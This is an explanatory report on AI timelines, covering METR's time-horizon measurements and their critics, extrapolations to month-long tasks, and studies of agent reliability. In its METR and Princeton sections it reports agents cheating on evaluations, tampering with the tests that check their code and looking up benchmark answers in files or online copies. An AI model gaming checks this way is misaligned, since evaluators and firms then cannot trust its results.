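Like those who hold the technical slow view, Ege Erdil believes AI lacks important abilities, but he expects developers to add them steadily. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, meaning all jobs that people can do from a computer at home. He noted that most people would consider this early. The economist William Nordhaus thought AI might need more than a century to surpass people at almost everything, while Amodei thought it might need only two or three years.

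Erdil's case is partly economic. He sees no trend in the amount of useful work AI does that would take it from a small share of the economy to all remote work in two or three years. Suppose, for illustration, that AI does remote work worth $100 billion a year and all remote work is worth $20 trillion. For AI to do all of it in 20 years, its contribution would have to grow 200-fold over that time.

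| Yearly growth in the value of AI's work | Time to grow 200-fold |
|---|---|
| It triples | just under 5 years |
| It doubles | about 8 years |
| It rises by 30% | about 20 years |

On these figures, a 20-year wait implies that AI revenue will grow by an average of only about 30% a year. It has recently grown much faster, so Erdil's date requires growth to slow considerably.

Erdil expects full automation to take a long time partly because of the abilities that AI hasn't yet shown. Many things that people do without effort have turned out to be hard for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, and he expects it to return as developers try to build complete agents. If it does, recent progress is a poor guide to future progress, because it covers only the abilities that happened to come first. When Patel asked him in 2025 why full automation should take so long after two years of rapid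 progress, Erdil replied that many people simply extended recent trends to 2027 or 2030. His own argument has a similar weakness, since nobody knows how many abilities are still missing or how long each will take to develop.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has since given an earlier date. His median for "full automation" in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, is 2040, about five years sooner than before if the phrase still refers to remote work. He sees a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, AI will improve its own software so fast that progress explodes without more computing power or new real-world data. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

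### What each view predicts

If the technical slow view is right, gains from present methods should level off for some kinds of work. Agents might keep getting better at programming and mathematics while their reliability at messy tasks barely improves. An agent six months into a job would also still make mistakes that a person would have stopped making in the first few weeks. The slow-adoption view doesn't predict this levelling off. Test scores could rise until the tests were useless, and reliability could rise too, while most firms kept their staff and changed their procedures only gradually.

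Of these authors, only Marcus and LeCun expect a stall, and they expect it in language models rather than in AI as a whole. Karpathy expected a decade of steady work on difficult problems. Erdil also expects steady progress, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will take decades to change most people's work. Patel used to expect slow progress until someone solved continual learning, but now expects a rapid acceleration.

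The two slow views also explain large companies' slow uptake of AI differently. In 2025, Patel thought these companies were holding back because they had found it hard to get work like an employee's out of a language model, not because their managers were set in their ways. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect many of the same companies to move slowly even with a much better product. Firms that had already seen an agent do a job dependably for a year would be a clearer test. If they soon handed over the whole job, the earlier delay was probably technical, whereas years of further hesitation would favour the slow-adoption view.

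## How long a task AI can complete, and how fast that length grows

Much of the case for AI doing work tasks reliably within five to ten years rests on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task each model can complete. METR plots them against the models' release dates, and forecasters extend the line to guess when AI will finish tasks that take a person weeks or months. The AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it gives almost no indication of whether AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. They disagree mostly about how METR gets the numbers.

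### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure with five steps:

1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained, has clear instructions and produces a result that a program can score.
2. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
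3. It puts a model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on time and tokens.
4. Software and staff look for attempts in which the agent got a good score by cheating, and human reviewers settle the final scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. It then reads off the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the length at which it is 80%.

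The curve gives the chance of success as a logistic function of the logarithm of *t*, the time a person needs for the task. The chance is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*), where *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which (*t*/*H*)^*b* equals one quarter.

In August 2025, METR first estimated that GPT-5 could complete 137-minute tasks 50% of the time and 25-minute tasks 80% of the time. Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

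The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes another fault.

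### The estimates so far

In January 2026 METR replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one, called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The new set has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on.

In the table below, the 50% figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from that release. The 80% figures for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from the first set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the one for Opus 4.5. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours on METR's chart.

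| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32 to 106) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours (1.2 to 3.4) | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) | 27 minutes |
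| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | about 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

The intervals widen as the models improve, which is one reason Cotra did not take the figure for Opus 4.6 literally. That figure was twice the one for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical accident. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. METR had first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, but lowered the estimate after finding a mistake in its analysis in March. The older figures in the table predate that correction, so some of them are probably a little high.

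The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because models also fail at some short tasks. It hardly grew for most of 2025. On the first set of tasks, the 50% horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 to 289 for Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes to 27. Models were improving at hard tasks much faster than they were becoming reliable at easier ones. The 80% horizon then rose about ninefold within months. The new tasks may explain some of that rise but probably not most of it, because they raised METR's 50% estimate by 55% for GPT-5 and by only 11% for Opus 4.5.

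METR doesn't test every important model, and it can take weeks or longer to publish a result. After updating its chart in May 2026, METR still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. So a gap at the end of the chart isn't evidence that progress has stopped.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of models' horizons against their release dates, using only models that had the longest horizon when they came out. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The result depends a good deal on the year in which the fit starts.

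| Period | Doubling time, first set | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Yearly growth, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For the first row of TH1.1, METR used its old estimates for models released before 2023 because it hadn't retested them. The table shows faster growth in recent years on both sets of tasks, so the new tasks don't fully explain the acceleration, though they do exaggerate it. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% under TH1.1 while its estimate for GPT-5 rose, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The whole TH1.1 trend is also based on only 11 record-setting models.

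Doubling the length of task AI can complete is easier at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

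This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, since a model that could do three-minute tasks needed little improvement to do half-hour ones. It matters less for growth since early 2025, when the best models already had horizons longer than half an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

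The past trend can't show when growth will slow. METR found in 2025 that an exponential curve fitted its data much better than a straight line did. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and small differences in the early data would enormously change the predicted ceiling. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of what companies spend on computing. Once that share is large, a company can no longer multiply its spending on reinforcement learning quickly without enlarging its whole computing budget.

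### How far the tasks resemble real work

Witkin's first objection is that the tasks are artificial. He takes much of his evidence from METR's original paper, which lists ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program has to be able to score the result, so few tasks are open-ended or require deciding what is worth doing. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents. It rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

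METR also rated its tasks for messiness, and no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result, since METR regards those tasks as closer to real work.

He has a good case about what models could do at the time. But the paper came out in March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour, so the 30% figure doesn't show what models can do now. METR accepts that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it has since found that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. It also found horizons growing exponentially in the other fields it examined, but from different levels. Across all economically valuable work, it expects horizons to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

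METR's task lengths also tend to overstate how long the work would take an experienced employee. The people METR pays to do the tasks are new to the project, so METR compares them with a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who already knows the code could finish many of the tasks faster, by a factor of up to ten according to an estimate that Naam cites. On a real project, an agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore manage only work that an insider would finish in a morning.

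Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, a much lower rate than one would expect from METR's chart.

### Whose working time METR measures

Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, whom he describes as METR's peers. METR says they are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That is a reasonable standard for judging whether AI can replace skilled programmers, but it doesn't address the group's small size. This problem is most serious for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest.

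In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than the right comparison group, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A true horizon of 12 hours could then be measured as five hours or as 28.

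METR has probably been underestimating the models by averaging only successful attempts when it calculates a task's length. Someone who gives up after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish, but that attempt doesn't count. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the slope of the line. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler suggests a possible source of one. Stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks, which only METR has the data to check. If so, METR's times for hard tasks are too short by the standard it applies to easy ones, and the horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows.

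So Witkin's point about the testers is a strong reason not to take "12 hours" literally, but it barely weakens the claim that horizons on such tasks have been doubling every few months.

### The 50% bar and cheating

Gary Marcus accepts that part of METR's work makes sense, but warns in *The latest AI scaling graph* that a graph can be intriguing without meaning very much. A 50% success rate is too low for dependable work. It can also mean either that a model succeeds about half the time on each task, or that it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

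METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could change the result completely. If a model succeeds at 99 tasks in a hundred, one broken scoring program looks the same as one real failure. If the curve from the formula for GPT-5 kept its shape up to 99%, the model's 99% horizon would be about half a minute.

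METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. The two trends have been similar over several years, but they diverged for months in 2025, when the 80% horizon barely grew. METR also has no measurements at the success rates most firms would require before letting an agent work unsupervised.

A newer problem is that agents sometimes cheat, satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the test that checks their code. Suppose an agent honestly completes 40% of 16-hour tasks and cheats its way to a passing score on another 20%. Its horizon is above 16 hours if METR counts the cheating as success, because it then passes 60% of these tasks, and below 16 hours if METR counts the cheating as failure. Failure is clearly the right score for someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone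 with a job, but it may understate what the model can do, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

### The November 2026 update

To find a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks the model usually solves and others it usually fails. By spring 2026, METR was running out of the second kind. When it added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

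METR released a new version on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. In the rest of the title, they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

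Human completion times are even harder to measure for longer tasks. If a task takes a month, METR has to pay for a month of skilled work to get a single measurement, and one person's time is a poor guide to how long others would need. Estimating the time avoids this expense, but the horizon then depends on how accurately someone can guess the length of a job nobody has done. Software projects are known for running late, so these guesses could be far off.

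Open-ended tasks cause a separate problem because people have to score them. For example, METR's own researchers graded the evaluations that models designed. Scoring by hand limits how many attempts METR can include, and the standard may shift between graders or from year to year. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but thinks much more work is needed.

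Because measurements are scarce, some forecasters estimate horizons from other scores. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. Under this rule, his figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly nine hours for the best OpenAI models of late 2026. Naam thinks such estimates are far too high for real work. They also depend on the link between the index and the horizon still holding for models that METR's older tasks could no longer measure.

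### From three hours to a working month

Extrapolation requires a starting horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the starting horizon, and the waiting time is that number multiplied by the doubling time.

Suppose the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, slightly below Naam's figure for Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours, based on a 2,000-hour working year. That is 54 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 5.8 times to reach it. The second column of the table shows how long that would take at three doubling times: roughly the recent one, the average since 2019, and a much slower one.

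| Doubling time | 80% success on METR's kind of task | 80% success where horizons are ten times shorter | 99% success on METR's kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 23 months (April 2028) | 36 months (May 2029) | 46 months (March 2030) |
| 7 months | 40 months (September 2029) | 64 months (September 2031) | 80 months (January 2033) |
| 12 months | 69 months (February 2032) | 109 months (June 2035) | 137 months (October 2037) |

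The first date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting value. Starting from four hours instead of 3.1 makes the date less than two months earlier, and an error of a factor of 2.3 in the human times shifts it by only five months. Changing the doubling time from four months to 12 delays it by almost four years.

The third column allows for work that AI does less well, or for employees who know their jobs better than METR's testers knew the tasks. Each tenfold reduction in the starting horizon adds 3.3 doublings. If horizons for some kinds of office work are a hundred times shorter than for METR's software tasks, agents would reach month-long tasks in that work in 2030 with a four-month doubling time and in 2038 with a 12-month one. These dates assume that horizons for that work grow as fast as they do for software.

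An agent with an 80% success rate would still fail one month-long project in five, so the last column uses 99%. It assumes that success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5. On that assumption, going from 80% to 99% takes another 5.7 doublings, about as many as going from three hours to a month. Under the constant failure rate model, it would take only 4.5. Nobody has measured a curve near 99%, so these dates are much less certain than the ones for 80%.

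Most office jobs don't include a single indivisible task that takes a month, so agents could become useful well before these dates. If the doubling time is seven months or less, every date in the table falls within ten years of 2026, but a doubling time of a year pushes the last date past that. Someone who expects to wait more than a decade for AI to do work like METR's tasks reliably has to believe either that growth will slow to about a third of its recent pace or that longer horizons won't bring 99% reliability.

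## Whether AI systems become more dependable as they become more capable

A model with a longer time horizon fails less often on tasks of any given length, so in that sense more capable agents are more dependable. But a firm that wants to let an agent work unsupervised also needs it to be consistent, robust, predictable and safe. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured these four properties separately from the share of tasks an agent completes, in a study whose final version appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

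### How the Princeton team tested agents

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest. One set of tasks was GAIA, 165 questions that most people can answer but that take several steps, such as finding a web page, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. The other was the airline part of τ-bench. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

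Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then ran the tasks again with disturbances:

- GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations such as "latest census pls";
- tools failed at random, with a probability of 20%;
- data arrived in a different format or under different field names.

After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded. A language model also searched the record of each attempt for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check.

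*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If *p* is the share of attempts in which it completes a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. For example, an agent might always complete six tasks out of ten, never complete two, and complete each of the last two in four attempts out of five. Its accuracy is 76%, and its outcome consistency is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.36) / 10, or 0.87.

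The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because an average would hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where agents have a limited set of actions, and barely on GAIA, where they search the open web.

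| Property | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Same result on repeated attempts | Little improvement |
| Coping with failed tools and changed formats | Most models already near the maximum |
| Coping with reworded requests | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Average confidence matches average success | Clear improvement |
| Higher confidence on the tasks it gets right | Some improvement on τ-bench, none or a decline on GAIA |
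| Obeying rules | Far fewer violations |

An agent that completes 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is accurate on average, but its ratings don't show which results to check. Ratings are more useful to a firm if they are higher for the tasks the agent gets right than for those it gets wrong, because the firm can then accept the high-confidence results and send the rest to staff. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at telling successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

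Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The team suggests that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between attempts. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the cost of an attempt varied widely, especially on GAIA. Rewording a question also did more damage on GAIA. An agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and build every later step on it, whereas τ-bench allows few valid actions.

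### A corrected formula and other limits

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, describes a scoring error in an earlier version of the study. The original formula compared the spread of an agent's results with the largest spread possible at that success rate. But it estimated the spread with a correction meant for small samples, which made it 25% too large with five attempts. A task with four successes in five attempts came out at −0.25, and the program replaced negative scores with zero. As a result, every task with mixed results scored zero, no matter how often the agent succeeded. Four outside readers noticed the error, and the current formula corrects it. The first version of the study covered 14 models and also found only modest gains.

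The team also discovered that agents could find answers to GAIA in a file they could open or on websites that host copies of the test. After blocking access to both and adding newer models, the team found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, with no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or anything newer, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds for the models of late 2026.

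The dashboard's scores are also a reason for some caution about the headline. The weakest agent completes only 17% of tasks but scores 0.69 for reliability, while the most reliable agent completes 75% and scores 0.87. The weakest agent scores well on outcome consistency (0.80) because it keeps failing the same tasks, and on robustness (0.92) because that score compares accuracy with and without disturbances, and it has little accuracy to lose. When reliability scores start this high, even a large improvement looks small. The most reliable agent's failure rate is 70% lower than the weakest agent's, and its distance from a perfect reliability score is 58% smaller, so the two improvements are fairly similar.

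However, part of the improvement in reliability is just higher accuracy. The team measures predictability with the Brier score, which compares stated confidence with results. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a score equal to its accuracy, so it would seem to become more predictable just by getting more answers right.

The findings on single properties are therefore more informative than the overall score. The most reliable agent has an outcome consistency of 0.83. With five attempts per task, that means it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for between 18% and 27% of tasks. Few firms would let such an agent work unsupervised where each mistake is expensive.

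Rabanser and colleagues mention further limits. Their two sets of tasks cover very little of what agents do at work, and they used a single scaffold for each, so products such as Claude Code might behave differently. The language model that judged safety can be wrong. Where possible, they also turned off the random variation that developers normally allow in a model's output, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

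The team also responds to the objection that a sufficiently capable system will be reliable, saying that you can't tell from a high score on a fixed test whether an agent will fail when someone rewords the request. That is true of today's agents, but someone planning for 2032 also needs to know how quickly failures become rarer as models improve.

### Ord's constant failure rate model

Ord proposed the constant failure rate model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025). In this simple model, the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, so an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

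The horizon at any success rate *p* is then the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times. Raising the success rate from 80% to 99% on tasks of the same length takes about 4.5 doublings of the horizon, or 18 months if horizons double every four months. Each further "nine", such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes another 3.3 doublings.

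In this model, the same improvement makes agents both more capable and more dependable. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, so dependable performance always follows after a fixed number of doublings. This would explain why METR found almost identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days. Ord also thought that if the chance of failure depends only on a task's length, agents are probably working through a chain of steps and are poor at recovering from mistakes.

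People did better than the model predicts. About half of METR's human testers succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. From that, the model implies that about 6% would succeed at 12-hour tasks, but more than 20% did. People may be better than AI systems at repairing their mistakes. The gap could also be a statistical effect of combining strong and weak testers, since the strong ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

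### Why 99% may be further away than that

If Ord's model were right, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. METR's estimates put the ratio at about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.6 for o3, 5.5 for GPT-5 and 10.7 for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, the corrected 50% horizon gives a ratio of roughly 12 if the 80% horizon is still about an hour. METR (2026) warns that such results increasingly depend on how analysts fit the curve, because recent models complete most of METR's tasks.

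Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data and let the failure rate change over the course of a task. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 0.5 raised to the power (*t*/*H*)^*k*, where *H* is the 50% horizon. If *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. If *k* is less than 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models failed less often overall, but their *k* was no closer to the human value.

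In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that an agent's failure rate probably isn't constant during a task. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than he had thought, and worse on short ones. An agent reaches 99% success only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), which is a problem for anyone who needs that level of reliability.

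The table below applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The middle column uses a *k* of 0.6, which Ord considers typical. The last column uses METR's logistic curve with the average slope from its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that slope, the odds of failure are multiplied by about 1.8 each time a task's length doubles.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | METR's curve |
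|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Doublings from 80% to 99% | 4.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The gap between 4.5 and 7.5 doublings is one year if the doubling time is four months, and three years if it is 12 months. The choice of curve can therefore matter as much as many other disagreements about dates.

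The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the falling failure rate curve with METR's curve for 14 models, and each curve fitted better for seven of them. The two are nearly the same at moderate success rates but differ where failures are rare. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell them apart at a failure rate of one in 10,000, and METR has 228. Ord slightly prefers the falling failure rate but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

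### Two kinds of task behind one curve

A large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. One possible cause is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Suppose that 70% of tasks at every length suit an agent, and its half-life on these is 25 hours. The other 30% contain something it handles badly, such as a confusing file format, and its half-life on them is 45 minutes. The failure rate is constant within each group.

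| Task length | Tasks that suit the agent | Tasks it handles badly | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 40% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 90% | 2% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 72% | almost 0% | 50% |

This imaginary agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, much like Opus 4.6. Nearly all the longer tasks it completes are of the kind that suits it, so the last column alone would wrongly suggest that its failure rate falls during a task. Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks would have this effect. METR's curves compare tasks of different lengths and don't record when in an attempt the agent went wrong, so they can't distinguish this explanation from Hamilton's.

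The explanation matters because a firm that can recognise the tasks that suit the agent, and assign only those, raises the 80% horizon from one hour to eight and the 99% horizon from two minutes to 22 without a better model. The Princeton results suggest that agents' own confidence is a poor guide to which tasks those are, but staff could sort tasks by type once they have enough experience of where the agent fails.

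If failures are instead mostly random and spread over all tasks, sorting tasks achieves nothing. Repeated attempts and independent checks help a great deal, because an agent that fails once will probably succeed next time. Retries and checks do little for tasks the agent always gets wrong. Developers have to find and fix the weakness behind those failures, or firms have to keep assigning the tasks to people.

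Agents seem to have both kinds of failure. Among METR's longest tasks, Opus 4.6 failed some every time and others only sometimes. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* describes a similar division, though Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers and so has an interest in the diagnosis. When a GPT or Claude model passed a task only sometimes, in about 74% of cases all its failed attempts missed the same item in the same way. Newer versions fixed many of these occasional failures but still failed 93–99% of the tasks that the earlier version had always failed.

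If those percentages held for every upgrade, between 50% and 90% of the persistent failures would remain after ten upgrades. That seems too pessimistic for software, given how quickly the time horizons METR measures have grown. It may be closer to the truth for kinds of work that developers rarely train on.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of a task's length by removing its other difficulties. It gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every round, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model needed no planning or outside knowledge and only had to avoid mistakes over many rounds.

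Larger models kept a running total correct for many more rounds, even when smaller ones were almost perfect at a single step. Because small error rates add up over many steps, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete about ten times as many steps before its chance of success drops to 50%, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

But accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and compared the results with those from an error-free history of the same length. The more mistakes the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another, because a language model continues the kind of text it is given. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before each answer largely avoided it.

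So the usual calculation, in which every step carries the same risk of error, is too optimistic for an agent whose earlier mistakes stay in its context. Most of the strongest models now reason before they answer, so this finding is less worrying for them than for older models. Adding numbers also tests a much narrower skill than most office work does.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and accepted that the model would make mistakes. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

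The program asked the model for one move at a time. Each request contained the rules, a strategy and the current position, but not the earlier moves, so old mistakes couldn't influence new ones. For every move, the program collected answers until one led the others by a fixed number of votes. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in those cases. With this method, a small, cheap model completed the whole puzzle without a wrong move.

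The effect of voting is easy to calculate if there are only two possible answers and each vote is independent. If each vote is correct with probability *p* and the first answer to lead by *m* votes wins, the correct answer wins with probability *p*^*m* / (*p*^*m* + (1 − *p*)^*m*). A model that is right 99% of the time will almost certainly make a mistake within the first thousand moves without voting. With a required lead of three votes, it has about a 34% chance of completing all million moves correctly, and with a lead of four, about 99%. A lead of four requires only a little over four answers per move on average.

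Voting makes the result worse in positions where the model makes a particular mistake more often than it finds the right move. If the model is right only 40% of the time in one kind of position, and a move needs a lead of four votes to win, the correct move wins just 16% of the time. The same problem arises with tasks an agent always fails. Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues note that models often share training data and fail in similar ways.

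For this method to work, somebody must be able to:

- divide the job into small steps before it starts;
- describe the current state briefly without leaving out anything important;
- compare answers automatically, so that the program can count votes;
- wait for the vote before any step takes effect.

Dividing a job can also make it less likely to succeed. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, and the work is instead split into one-hour pieces for 12 fresh agents, without any checks. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of completing the whole task is still 50%. If failures are concentrated near the start, with a *k* of 0.6, the chance falls to 15%, because each fresh agent goes through the risky early stage again. Splitting helps when each piece has its own vote or test that catches most mistakes.

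Some office work meets these conditions. A firm could have several agents copy figures from 10,000 invoices into a ledger, compare the results and send every disagreement to a clerk. This would be much harder for a dispute over one of those invoices. The agents would have to decide which old emails matter, no two would write the same reply, and several might make the same wrong assumption about what the customer had agreed to.

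## How AI agents perform on real work compared with tests

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its coding agents finish the work that its researchers give them. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI counted only tasks that the agents completed on their own. People at the company wanted these tasks done, so the figures are a closer measure of ordinary work than benchmark scores are.

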